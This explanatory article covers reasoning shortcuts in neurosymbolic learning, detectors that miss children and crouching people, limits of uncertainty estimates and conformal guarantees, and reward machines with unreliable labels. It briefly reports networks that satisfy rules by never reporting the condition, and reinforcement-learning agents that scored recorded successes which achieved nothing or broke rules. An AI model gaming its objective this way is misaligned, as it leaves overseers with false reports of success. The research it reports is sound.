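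*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder way to comply with a rule, in which networks satisfy "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. A car could satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, then stop" by never reporting a pedestrian. The danger is greatest when engineers have few labels and train the network mainly on the rule, because the network can then score perfectly on compliance without having learned the concepts.

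### Twenty-six shortcuts

Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, for example "pedestrian, no red light". A classifier that makes the same mistake on all images of one kind turns each g into some combination r(g). For a perfect classifier, r(g) = g every time. In the formal definition that Marconato and colleagues give, r is a reasoning shortcut if

- r(g) differs from g for at least one combination,
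- the network is able to learn a classifier that produces r, and
- β(r(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in training.

The full definition also allows r to spread its probability over several combinations. It covers a classifier that identifies every training combination correctly but misidentifies one absent from training.

More data of the same kind cannot rule out these shortcuts, as in Bembenek and Murray's examples. If β gives the same decision for two combinations, a classifier that always mistakes the first for the second, but is otherwise perfect, fits the labels as well as the correct one, even with infinitely many images. The data therefore cannot determine which f is correct, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

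The number of shortcuts follows from the same reasoning. Leaving aside classifiers that hedge, it is

(number of learnable maps r with β(r(g)) = β(g) for every g in training) − 1,

where the 1 is the perfect map. With two concepts there are four combinations, and r can send each of them to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 maps. Most of these would cause wrong decisions. "Neither" is the only combination that means "go", so r must leave it alone. The other three all mean "stop", and r can send each of them to any of those three, in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. One of the 27 is correct, and **the other 26 are shortcuts**.

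In general, M combinations that share a decision multiply the number of fitting maps by M to the power M. Suppose the engineers add the concept "green light" and let the car go only if the light is green and there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light. Seven of the eight combinations then mean "stop". If all eight occur in training, the number of shortcuts is 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542.

These counts show how little the decisions reveal about the concepts. They don't give the probability that training will end in a shortcut, because training doesn't pick a map at random. If the engineers recorded why the car had to stop (for a person, a light or both), each combination would have its own label and the count would fall to zero. But they would then be labelling the concepts, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

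The count also falls to zero if each output may depend only on the true value of its own concept. "Pedestrian" may then react to pedestrians in any consistent way, but not to red lights, and the reverse holds for "red light". Each output has four options: it can be right, inverted, always true or always false. This leaves 4 × 4 = 16 maps, and the decisions eliminate all but one:

1. On a clear road the car must go, so both outputs must be false when their concepts are absent.
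2. When only a pedestrian is present, the car must stop. "Red light" is false by step 1, so "pedestrian" must be true.
3. When only a red light is present, "red light" must be true for the same reason.

Both outputs are now correct in every case, so no shortcut remains. But the proof needs training images of all three kinds. If every pedestrian in the training images stands at a red light, step 2 has no image to use, and "pedestrian" can always be false without causing a wrong decision in training. When someone later crosses on a green light, the car drives on, even though the rule hasn't changed.

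Even with complete data, the constraint doesn't always remove every shortcut. For the rule that reports whether two bits differ, Marconato and colleagues count 15 shortcuts without the constraint and one with it. The remaining one is Bembenek and Murray's swap of 0 and 1.

### When decisions are enough

Under certain conditions, training on decisions alone does produce the right concepts. The identifiability theorem in Marconato and colleagues' overview makes four assumptions.

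- The concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the decision. This fails if drivers in the data also stopped for dogs and the system has no symbol for dogs.
- Each image settles which concepts are true. Fog or a parked van can prevent this.
- Each combination of concepts leads to exactly one decision.
- The rule layer becomes less certain when the classifier hedges between combinations that call for different decisions. If f gives "neither" and "pedestrian only" a probability of 0.5 each, for example, the layer must not be certain of either decision. Systems based on probabilistic logic meet this condition.

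If these assumptions hold and the count of shortcuts is zero, every system that fits the decisions as well as possible has learned the correct concepts. The count leaves out classifiers that spread their probability over several concepts, but the last assumption extends the result to them.

The theorem turns a vague worry about meaning into something engineers can check before training. But it applies to systems that have reached the best possible fit to unlimited data, and it guarantees correct concepts only on the kinds of image in those data, so it doesn't cover a person in an unfamiliar posture.

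The number of maps grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts, so checking the count by hand is feasible only for the smallest tasks. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of adjustable tasks with measures of concept quality and procedures for checking whether a task admits shortcuts. Its counting tool, countrss, translates the conditions on r into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. According to Marconato and colleagues, the estimate is close to the true count with high probability. The tool assumes that the network processes each object separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers.

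*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies the simpler problem of whether a set of rules admits any shortcut, and how much computation it takes to find out. Engineers could use such a check to reject a risky rule, and use countrss to compare two rules that both fail the check.

A hand-written rule helps here, which is a point in favour of symbolic goals. Some systems learn the rule from data along with the concepts, so errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. Marconato and colleagues report that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber the ordinary kind, and that concept labels alone may not lead such a system to the right rule. Writing β by hand stops the system from learning a wrong rule that compensates for wrong concepts, but it can still misread the street in 26 ways.

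### What the networks learned

The counts cover only possible outcomes. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which three kinds of hybrid system learned from final answers. The systems were DeepProbLog; the Semantic Loss, which penalises a network during training if its outputs conflict with the rule; and Logic Tensor Networks, which treat truth as a matter of degree.

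In the simplest task, the systems had to report whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd. The training data contained every combination, and the systems received the true bits as input, so they had nothing to perceive. For each kind of system, the researchers collected 30 networks that answered almost perfectly, and all of them had learned shortcuts. In a second task, the systems had to add two handwritten digits. Every pair of digits occurred in training, but the share of networks that learned shortcuts was still 97% for DeepProbLog, 83% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero in both tasks.

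So shortcuts are common when the network can mix its inputs, and processing the inputs separately can remove them when the data are complete. In the next test, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Two even digits can have the same sum as two odd ones (4 + 8 and 5 + 7 are both 12), so a network can read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still add correctly.

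All systems in this test processed the digits separately and still learned the wrong values for them. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines the share of a system's positive reports that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On the sums, DeepProbLog scored 85, the Semantic Loss 99 and Logic Tensor Networks 98. **On the digits, none of the three scored above 0.3.** Random guesses among ten digits would score about 10, so the networks had learned to misread the digits consistently.

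The researchers then used the full version of BDD-OIA, which has 21 concepts and four actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. They tested only DeepProbLog, because it was the only one of their three systems that guarantees compliance with the rules. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten runs. The entropy term is added to the training objective to encourage the network to use all its concept values about equally often.

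| How the system learned | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| with entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| with concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Classifier trained on concept labels only, rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Earlier model with a learned linear layer in place of the rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

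Without concept labels, the system chose actions about as well as any in the table, but its concepts were much worse than they could have been. For some actions, it mapped every true combination of concepts to the same predicted combination, much as a car might classify everything as a red light. The scores are averages over all 21 concepts, so they don't show how often the system confused pedestrians with red lights.

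An action score of 71 is also far from the perfect fit that the theorems assume. Part of the low concept score must come from the difficulty of recognising the concepts, since even the classifier trained directly on concept labels scored only 60. The gap of about 21 points between 39 and 60 is the better measure of the effect of training without concept labels.

The usual practice of selecting the model with the best action score can favour a system with bad symbols. In the table, the best action score (first column) belongs to the system in the second row, whose concepts score well below those of any system trained on concept labels. The model in the last row does well on both concepts and actions, but it lacks the written rules and therefore the guarantee they provide.

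Work since 2023 hasn't overturned these findings. In 2024, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* called obtaining good concepts "a far-from-solved problem" in both hybrid and purely neural systems. Marconato and colleagues find that shortcuts occur naturally in research benchmarks, but consider it hard to judge how often they occur in real applications.

### Labelling the concepts

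The direct remedy is to label the concepts in the training images. On BDD-OIA, this raised the concept score from 39 to about 60 and lowered the action score by about three points. It didn't work for left turns, because annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent in many images and the system learned to report them as absent.

Labels for some images may not be enough. In the worst case, according to Marconato and colleagues, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and misread the rest. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have 2²¹ combinations, or about two million. Many of these will never occur on a road, but with so many combinations, partial labelling can't guarantee that the network reads the rest correctly. Large pretrained models could supply labels with less human effort, but they sometimes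 get even basic visual concepts wrong.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes labelling only a few examples of each concept. The network averages its internal representations of these examples into a prototype, then assigns a concept to a new image according to how close the image lies to each prototype. The paper reports significantly better concepts with very few labels, on both BDD-OIA and artificial tasks. If the examples of each concept form a separate cluster in the network's representation, a few labels can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling would. Such separate clusters are plausible for handwritten digits but less so for crowded streets, and Marconato and colleagues list the method among those that did not prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

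Engineers might instead rename the concepts after training. This would fix the swapped classifier, whose "red light" output reliably detects pedestrians, but it cannot fix a classifier that outputs "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, because that output doesn't distinguish them. Someone would also have to label enough images to find out which kind of classifier it is.

### Training on several tasks

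A second remedy is to train the same classifier on several tasks with different rules. A map r then has to give the right answers in all of them, so fewer maps are possible.

In the ambulance example, suppose the training data record both the ordinary and the emergency decision for each street scene. "Red light only" is now the one combination that means "stop" ordinarily and "go" in an emergency, so the classifier must get it right. "Pedestrian only" and "both" still lead to the same pair of decisions, so 2² = 4 maps fit the data. Three of them are shortcuts, down from 26. In all three, "pedestrian" is true exactly when a pedestrian is there. The classifier can still be wrong about whether there is also a red light, but that error does not change the decision under either rule.

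Marconato and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with three pairs of digits. Systems that learned only to add scored zero on the digits. Those that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78 on the digits, although their products were almost always right. Systems that learned both tasks together scored between 98 and 100 on both digits and answers. A developer who checked only the products would not have known that the digits were unreliable and that another arithmetic rule might therefore fail.

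A smaller example in Marconato and colleagues' overview shows that the choice of tasks matters. A network learns from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can get both right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding a second task, judging whether the first digit is larger, rules out this reading but still allows others, such as reading 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

The overview claims that replacing the comparison with the product leaves only the correct reading. This isn't quite right, because neither a sum nor a product depends on the order of the digits. A network that reads every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. The sum, product and comparison together determine all four digits. Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would also do so, since the first determines the 5 and the others then determine the rest.

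The difficulty is finding suitable tasks and labelling the answers. For the ambulance, somebody would need to record correct emergency decisions for ordinary street scenes and think of emergencies before the first vehicle is built. Nobody yet has an efficient general method for designing tasks that remove the shortcuts.

Engineers can sometimes get a similar effect by adding a constraint to the rule. If β also states that a light is never red and green at once, a classifier that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will contradict β whenever a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light. This requires no labels, but it does require an expert who can see which constraint is missing and images in which that constraint matters. It doesn't work for addition, because any change to the rule would make it a different operation.

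### Constraining the network

Separate processing removed every shortcut in the 2023 tests with complete data, without requiring extra labels. Another theorem in Marconato and colleagues' overview gives a loose guarantee for limited data. It applies when one network reads each of k inputs in turn and the rule gives a different answer for each value that all k inputs might share. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all have different sums. The share of misread inputs is then at most of the order of the k-th root of the share of wrong answers. For two digits, an error rate of 1% in the sums still allows an error rate of roughly 10% in the digits.

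This constraint is much harder to impose on a street scene than on a pair of digits. An engineer can cut an image of two digits down the middle, but to make "pedestrian" depend only on pedestrians, she must first find the part of the scene that contains them. That requires either hand-drawn boxes, which are rarely available, or a pretrained object detector. The detector makes its own errors, and the meaning of "pedestrian" then depends on how the detector learned it. The proof that the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to zero assumes that the objects have already been located.

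Other constraints act through the training objective. A reconstruction penalty requires the network to redraw its input from the concepts and some information about style. This discourages the network from treating two digits as the same concept, because it couldn't then tell which to draw, but it still allows the network to swap two digits consistently. Redrawing a whole street from a list of concepts is so difficult that Marconato and colleagues consider the method impractical for such images. The entropy term is easier to use and raised the concept score on BDD-OIA from 39 to 48 without lowering the action score, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

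Combinations of remedies did better in the 2023 test with even and odd digits. With reconstruction, the entropy term and some concept labels, the digit score rose to 96 for DeepProbLog and 99 for Logic Tensor Networks. Concept labels alone had left both below 1. The Semantic Loss reached only 47 with all three remedies and did best, at 62, without the entropy term. A developer therefore cannot assume that a combination that works in one system will work in another.

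### Ensembles that signal doubt

If shortcuts remain after all this, the system can at least flag which of its concepts are doubtful. But Marconato and colleagues report that ordinary hybrid systems tend to be very confident even about concepts with the wrong meaning.

Part of the cause is how these systems represent probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian is on the road and the training data don't determine whether the right label is "pedestrian" or "red light". A classifier that reflected this ambiguity would give each label a probability of 0.5. But many networks treat the two concepts as independent, which implies a 0.25 probability that neither is present. The system would then be only 75% sure that it should stop. Training penalises this doubt, which pushes the network towards full confidence in one label, whether or not it is correct.

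BEARS, a method from 2024, avoids the problem by training several classifiers. An extra term in the training objective rewards them for finding different readings that all lead to correct decisions. One may learn the correct concepts and another the swapped ones. Both lead to "stop" when the input is the pedestrian, so the combined system is still certain of its decision. But it is uncertain about the concepts that the decisions leave open, because the classifiers' average is 0.5 for both "pedestrian" and "red light", whereas they agree about "green light".

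BEARS requires training and running five to ten classifiers, which its developers found to be enough. In their experiments, it flagged doubtful concepts better than other methods of estimating uncertainty. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. It matched or improved on BEARS in how well its confidence fitted its accuracy and in how accurate its concepts were out of distribution.

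Neither method removes a shortcut, but a designer can use the classifiers' uncertainty. She could require the ambulance to stop whenever the probability of "pedestrian" exceeds 0.1. It would then stop for the person in the street instead of endangering them, but it would be overcautious and also stop at a red light with nobody crossing, because the classifiers disagree there in the same way. She could also have people label the images on which the classifiers disagree most. According to Marconato and colleagues, this deals with shortcuts using fewer concept labels than standard methods of choosing what to label.

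Disagreement between the classifiers is informative only if they have learned different interpretations. If they all learned from the same pictures of upright people, they may all miss someone lying in the road, and their agreement will look like confidence.

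## Person detectors on people unlike those in their training data

Direct labels would have exposed the driving model's confusion of pedestrians with red lights. Many such labels exist for the concept "human", and researchers have worked on person detectors for decades, so if direct labelling can establish the meaning of any concept, it should be able to do so for "human".

### How a detector learns "human"

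Annotators draw a box around each person in a set of images. The network outputs boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1, and training raises the scores of boxes that match a drawn one and lowers the others. Two boxes usually count as a match if the area they share is at least half the total area they cover. Engineers then set the score above which a box counts as a person.

In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) trained a person detector for a study of construction robots. They started with YOLO11s, a small network already trained to detect everyday objects, and trained it further on 200 images with 536 boxes around workers. They set the threshold at 0.45, which gave the best balance between misses and false alarms on another 50 images. The detector found 87.5% of the people in those 50 images, a measure called recall.

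The labels determine what "human" means on images like these, but training on them does little to correct errors on rare cases. If one labelled person in a thousand is lying down, a detector that misses everyone lying down loses only a tenth of a percentage point of recall. Missing labels can also make the detector worse. If the annotators overlook a person, or a later cleaning step deletes the box, training treats that person as background and lowers the detector's score for them.

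### Children, darkness and rain

In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023; journal version 2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, leaving out people who were very small in the image or mostly hidden. On average, the detectors missed 23.8% of the adults and 43.9% of the children. An older audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found that detectors performed clearly worse on children. Both papers cite the fatal Uber collision of 2018 as a reason for the research.

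The best detectors had the largest relative gap between adults and children. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, a rate about five times as high. Because children made up only 3% of the labelled people, its overall miss rate was still below 6%, and a developer who looked only at that figure would not have seen the gap.

Li and colleagues also compared the detectors' performance by day and at night. The table gives the miss rates, in per cent, for five of the eight detectors and the average for all eight.

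| Detector | Adults, day | Adults, night | Children, day | Children, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5 | 6.8 | 25.6 | 33.8 |
| YOLOX | 10.8 | 17.8 | 40.8 | 54.9 |
| MGAN | 27.9 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 69.0 |
| CSP | 28.6 | 63.4 | 46.9 | 76.1 |
| ALFNet | 26.5 | 65.1 | 49.4 | 83.1 |
| Average of eight | 18.8 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 63.2 |

The first two detectors in the table recognise many kinds of object, and the other three specialise in pedestrians. The specialists deteriorated far more at night, likely because of their training data. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used versions of the same three trained on CityPersons, a collection of daytime street images, and Li and colleagues probably did too. Broad training therefore seems to protect a detector better than specialised training, at least when the light changes. The night figures for children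 are less certain than the others because they come from only about 70 children.

Rain raised the average miss rate from 17.9% to 29.1% for adults and from 39.2% to 50.6% for children. But every individual rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that only 20 children were in that sample.

The results for skin tone were less clear. Li and colleagues found almost no average difference, and where the general detectors did show a difference, they missed light-skinned people slightly more often. By contrast, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, found that face detectors performed notably worse on the faces of Black people. When they left each of four ethnic groups out of the training data in turn, the disparity between groups grew most without Black faces. Because that experiment changed the training data, it is better evidence that the data matter than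 a comparison of finished detectors.

Li and colleagues suspect that children are harder to detect because they are smaller. Both the children and the people the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes. This explanation may be right, but the study did not compare children with adults who appeared the same size in the image, so an unfamiliar body shape might also contribute. The age gap remained when the study removed up to 80% of the adults from the test set. This makes the measurement more reliable, but it does not test the effect of having few children in the training data.

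Whether missing a child is a failure of capability or of goals depends on the cause. It is a failure of capability if the child covers too few pixels, as with the person in the dark hallway, but could be a failure of goals if the detector has learned too narrow a meaning of "human". None of these detectors has learned a clean substitute such as "adult", however. Cascade R-CNN still found about three in four children, so "avoid adults" would be too poor a description of the behaviour of a robot using it to meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. The results show instead that the learned meaning of "human" covers people gradually less reliably as they become less like those in the training data.

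### Posture and partial views

Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined posture and hidden body parts in 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They tested eight detectors, among them versions of YOLOv12, a general detector from 2025. With a score threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was

- about 21 points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden,
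- about 12 points higher when a wrist, elbow or shoulder was hidden,
- 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together than for people with bent or spread legs, and
- 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind.

People seen from the side are often crossing the road, and people with their legs together are often standing still. The gaps remained when the researchers kept only figures taller than 110 pixels, so the cause isn't small size. Rarity doesn't explain all of the gaps either, because three quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed these people more often than people with bent elbows.

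The choice of threshold matters as much as any of these differences. The small version of YOLOv12 missed 6% of pedestrians when every box counted, 20% at a threshold of 0.25, 31% at 0.5 and 62% at 0.75. A rule such as "never push a human" therefore covers more or fewer people depending on the threshold, which isn't part of the rule. Lowering the threshold protects more people but also makes the robot stop more often for coats and lamp posts that it mistakes for people.

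At a threshold of 0.25, further training the same detector on pedestrians reduced the effect of a hidden left ankle from about 33 points to 21, but widened the gap between side and back views from 3.7 points to 7.9.

Agarwal and colleagues studied postures closer to that of the resident on the floor: kneeling, squatting and bending deeply. Their company's robots work among crews who install solar panels, often in these positions. To build a library of poses, they ran a pipeline that detects people, estimates the positions of their joints and discards uncertain estimates. Only 84 of the 3,762 people it kept, about 2%, were in a low posture. This was partly because of the filter, which people in low postures passed an estimated 0.26 to 0.66 times as often as others, depending on which of four methods was used to identify those postures. The size of the effect is uncertain because the true postures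 of the rejected people are unknown. But the filter, which was meant to improve the labels, was probably removing the people who would have been most useful for training the detector.

They then placed computer-generated workers in 200 simulated construction scenes and ran the YOLO11s detector on them. It found 54.6% of the 968 workers when they stood upright, and about 17 percentage points fewer when the same figures took poses from the library. A crouching person also covers less of the image, so the researchers repeated the test on 130 well-separated figures, matching the standing and crouching versions in height. The gap in this group was 29 points at the original sizes, 18 when they shrank the standing figures and 25 when they enlarged the crouching ones, so height explained less than half of it.

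Swapping one set of computer-generated humans for another, with everyone still standing, also changed recall by 17 points. The detector was evidently sensitive to how the figures looked, so the loss of recall on real workers could be larger or smaller than in the simulation.

More labelled data can close such a gap. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) describes a detector trained further on indoor images that include people sitting or lying on the floor. On 237 test images from the same collection, it found 96% of the people in those positions and 98% of the other people. A small detector can evidently learn to recognise people on the floor, which supports calling the household robot's failure a failure of goals rather than capabilities.

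### Detectors that accept any word

Many newer detectors, called open-vocabulary detectors, learn from images paired with text. The user types the word to look for, such as "person" or "worker", instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories. These detectors learn from far more varied images than a pedestrian detector does, so they might have a broader concept of "human".

Agarwal and colleagues ran one of them, OWLv2, on their simulated scenes. Its recall fell by 14.7 points when the workers crouched or bent, and by 10 points with box heights matched. This loss was somewhat smaller than the YOLO11s detector's, though in the smaller group of 130 people the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

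Poor images cause larger losses in accuracy. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested six families of open-vocabulary detectors on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. When they pixelated the photographs, one version of GLIP fell from 46.6 to 26.2 and one version of YOLO-World from 45.4 to 10.1. The strongest model, GLEE-Pro, fell only from 61.7 to 51.8. Robustness depended mainly on the part of the network that processes the image, and bigger networks generally did better. Adding phrases such as "low-resolution" to the text descriptions made almost no difference.

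Pathak and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training the detector further on the new conditions. Training all of GLIP on a large set of driving images raised its score on such images from 31.4 to 66.4. On DAWN, a separate set of driving images in bad weather, the score rose only from 33.8 to 36.0, and on everyday photographs it fell from 46.6 to 3.0. When they froze the original network and trained only a small addition to it, the score on photographs fell less, to 33.4, but the gain on driving images was also smaller. These scores cover all the object types in each collection, so they do not show how much of the loss was in detecting people. Even so, an engineer who retrains a detector for one building should test it again everywhere else it is used.

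Claims of robustness in this field need careful reading. COCO-O is a common test set with 6,782 images from six visual domains, according to *GramLoop* (2026), and it uses the same categories as COCO. *RT-DETR-World* (2026) reports strong robustness for a new open-vocabulary detector on it, measured by

effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO,

where AP is average precision. The formula credits a detector for everything above 45% of its ordinary score. A detector that scored 50 on COCO and 30 on COCO-O would have a positive effective robustness of 7.5, even though it had lost two fifths of its performance. A good result on this measure means that the detector loses less than expected, and a robot's owner would also want to know what it loses.

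An object's surroundings still influence these detectors too, much as snow influenced the classifier that was supposed to recognise wolves. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) replaced only the backgrounds in 10,578 images, three times each, and found that performance dropped less in detectors trained to give consistent results across backgrounds. *Towards Domain-Generalized Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2026) traces part of the weakness to CLIP, a model that many such detectors build on. CLIP was trained to match whole images with captions, not individual objects with words.

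Pathak and Agarwal tested networks smaller than the largest multimodal models of 2026, which may do better. But those larger models are slow and expensive to run many times a second on a moving robot, so for now the smaller detectors are more relevant to a rule about collisions.

### Can the classifier tell that an input is unfamiliar?

A robot that could detect when its classifier was likely to be unreliable could stop and call someone. Out-of-distribution detection methods score how unfamiliar an input is. The simplest uses the classifier's own confidence and treats a low top probability as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of the input lies from those of the training images. If the score crosses a threshold, the system abstains, withholding a classification and falling back on a safe action.

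Confidence is a poor guide when a classifier has learned the wrong meaning. *OODBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models on shifted data, reports that these models often make very confident false predictions. In *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025), the detector YOLOv5x mostly labelled a simulated person in an atypical shape as "dog", with high confidence. *OOVDet* (2026) shows a standard detector confidently assigning unknown objects to familiar categories, and proposes a method that gives such objects a higher unfamiliarity score. That method would help a robot that met an unknown machine in the hallway. A resident on the floor is a harder case, because "human" is in the vocabulary and only the posture is new. If the network represents her much as it represents a heap of laundry, she will be close to the training images and may get a low unfamiliarity score.

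Another difficulty is that detectors score only the boxes they propose, and a person they miss entirely may have no box. In that case, the robot has no uncertain detection to examine, and the floor appears empty. Checking each detection would not reveal the problem, though a check on the whole scene could still flag something unusual.

Conformal prediction replaces informal confidence with a guarantee. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that they did not use in training, and compute for each a score s(x, y) that is high when the classifier finds the true label y implausible for the input x. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to y. They choose a tolerated error rate α and take as a cutoff q the k-th smallest score, where

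k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a new input, the system outputs every label whose score is no higher than q. If C(x) is that set of labels, then

P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose the household robot's engineers use 999 hallway pictures that all contain a person, and choose α = 0.01. Then k is 990. If the 990th smallest score is 0.93, the robot must treat "human" as possible whenever the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.07. The guarantee holds because a new picture of a person is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking of scores, so it has a 99% chance of falling among the first 990. This is true even if the classifier is bad, but the probability cutoff is then so low that the robot keeps stopping.

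The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that the old pictures and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. This holds if the engineers draw all of them at random from the same hallways, but not if they collect the 999 old pictures in an office and then send the robot to a care home. Suppose 40% of the people it meets there are lying down, which nobody in the office did, and the other 60% resemble the office workers. The guarantee then covers 99% of the 60%, or about 59% of all the people it meets, and doesn't apply to those lying down. The robot's computation is the same as before, and nothing in its output indicates the change. Engineers who know how the mix of people differs can correct for it by giving some of the old pictures more weight, but this doesn't help if none of those pictures shows a person lying down.

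Even when exchangeability holds, 99% is an average over all people. If 2% of them are lying down and the robot includes "human" among the possible labels for only 60% of that group, it can still reach 99% overall by doing so for 99.8% of everyone else. Engineers can fix this by calibrating separately for each posture, if they know which postures to separate. The guarantee can also fail when the planner selects routes that look empty, because the pictures taken along those routes are no longer a random sample.

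Abstaining also causes unnecessary stops. Suppose the robot passes 1,000 hallway scenes, 20 of which contain someone on the floor, and a check for unfamiliar input catches 18 of the 20 while also stopping the robot in 5% of the ordinary scenes. The robot stops 67 times, and 49 of those are false alarms. If a member of staff needs two minutes to look at each stop, that is over two hours of work. A stricter setting that catches 19 of the 20 might stop the robot in 20% of the ordinary scenes. It would then stop 215 times, so finding one more person would take staff almost five more hours. A care home might accept this for a laundry robot, which can wait safely in a hallway, but a car on a motorway often can't stop safely.

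### Symbolic structure inside perception

Some researchers propose building rules into perception so that a system can detect when its classifications make no sense together. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, do this for vehicles that combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Their system builds a scene graph for each sensor, listing objects and relations between them such as "in front of" and "near", and then compares the two graphs.

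In their main example, an attacker alters the lidar data so that a van seems much farther away than it is, but along the same line of sight. The van's outline still matches the camera image, so an ordinary consistency check passes. In their analysis, an attacker could shift a vehicle's apparent position by more than 40 metres in this way with the outlines still overlapping by over 90%. The scene graphs differ, however, because a large pretrained model infers one spatial relation between the van and a truck from the camera image, and hand-written rules derive another from the altered lidar data.

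Hallyburton and Pajic demonstrate this in feasibility studies and give detailed results for one simulated scene with four objects. The rest of the design is a proposal to test each graph against common-sense knowledge, follow relations over time and use the graphs when merging sensor data. They acknowledge that noisy or incomplete graphs can lead to wrong conclusions and that the pretrained model is too slow for real-time use.

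Comparing the lidar with the camera could help the resident on the floor, although they did not test such a case. The lidar would register a long, low object where the camera's classifier detected nothing, and the mismatch could make the robot stop. This works because the two sensors' errors have different causes. Ono's detector follows a similar principle. It identifies people by how their clothing reflects light at different wavelengths, so an unusual posture should affect it less.

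A rule can also combine several visible features into a concept. *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model lists features in the training images and a language model combines them into rules. One such rule is that a cell with dark-stained nuclei and certain granules is a basophil, a type of white blood cell. For a new image, another vision-language model estimates the probability of each feature. Each rule's score is the probability of its least probable feature, and each class takes the score of its highest-scoring rule. The system then averages this result with an ordinary model's direct prediction. In one example, the ordinary model gave the correct cell type a probability of 0.48 and narrowly favoured another, but the rules gave the correct type 0.95, which reversed the decision.

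Across five collections of medical, satellite and nature images, the system improved on an earlier rule-based method by about 5 points on average. The earlier method took its features only from the class names. Taking them from images removed up to half of the features that did not appear in the pictures. Absolute accuracy was sometimes poor, and on blood cells it never exceeded 20% in the main comparison. None of the five tests involved detecting people.

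A robot that defines "human" as something with a head, limbs and clothing might recognise a person lying down when a single classifier fails. But a blanket would hide the person's limbs, and the "head" classifier may itself have been trained on pictures of upright people.

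## Agents trained on formal tasks with unreliable labels

The rules so far applied to what the classifier reported at that moment, such as a person in the space ahead. Many tasks also need memory. A robot that must fetch a package and bring it home has to track whether it has the package yet. If a classifier supplies that record, one wrong label can affect every later decision.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies how agents behave when they learn formal tasks with unreliable labels. Some of the agents learned to do things that they recorded as successes but that achieved nothing or broke a rule.

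### How a reward machine keeps track

The simplest task takes place in a mine, represented as a small grid. A robot must dig up at least one lump of gold and deliver it to a depot in the bottom-left corner. The four cells along the right edge yield gold. Two cells in the second column yield worthless iron pyrite, which the robot can't reliably tell from gold.

The robot's position alone doesn't determine its reward, because reaching the depot gives a reward of 1 with gold and 0 without it. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that, in this task, keeps track of whether the robot has gold. It has three states: "no gold yet" (the starting state), "has gold", and a final state. It uses two concepts, "gold", which is true when the robot digs in a gold cell, and "depot", which is true when the robot is at the depot.

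A labelling function connects the machine to the mine. At every step it takes the robot's old position, its action and its new position, and returns the set of concepts that are true. A successful run goes like this:

1. The robot walks to the right-hand edge. No concept is true, so the machine stays in "no gold yet" and pays nothing.
2. The robot digs. The labelling function returns "gold", and the machine moves to "has gold". It still pays nothing.
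3. The robot walks back, and the machine stays in "has gold".
4. The robot reaches the depot. The labelling function returns "depot", and the machine pays 1 and stops.

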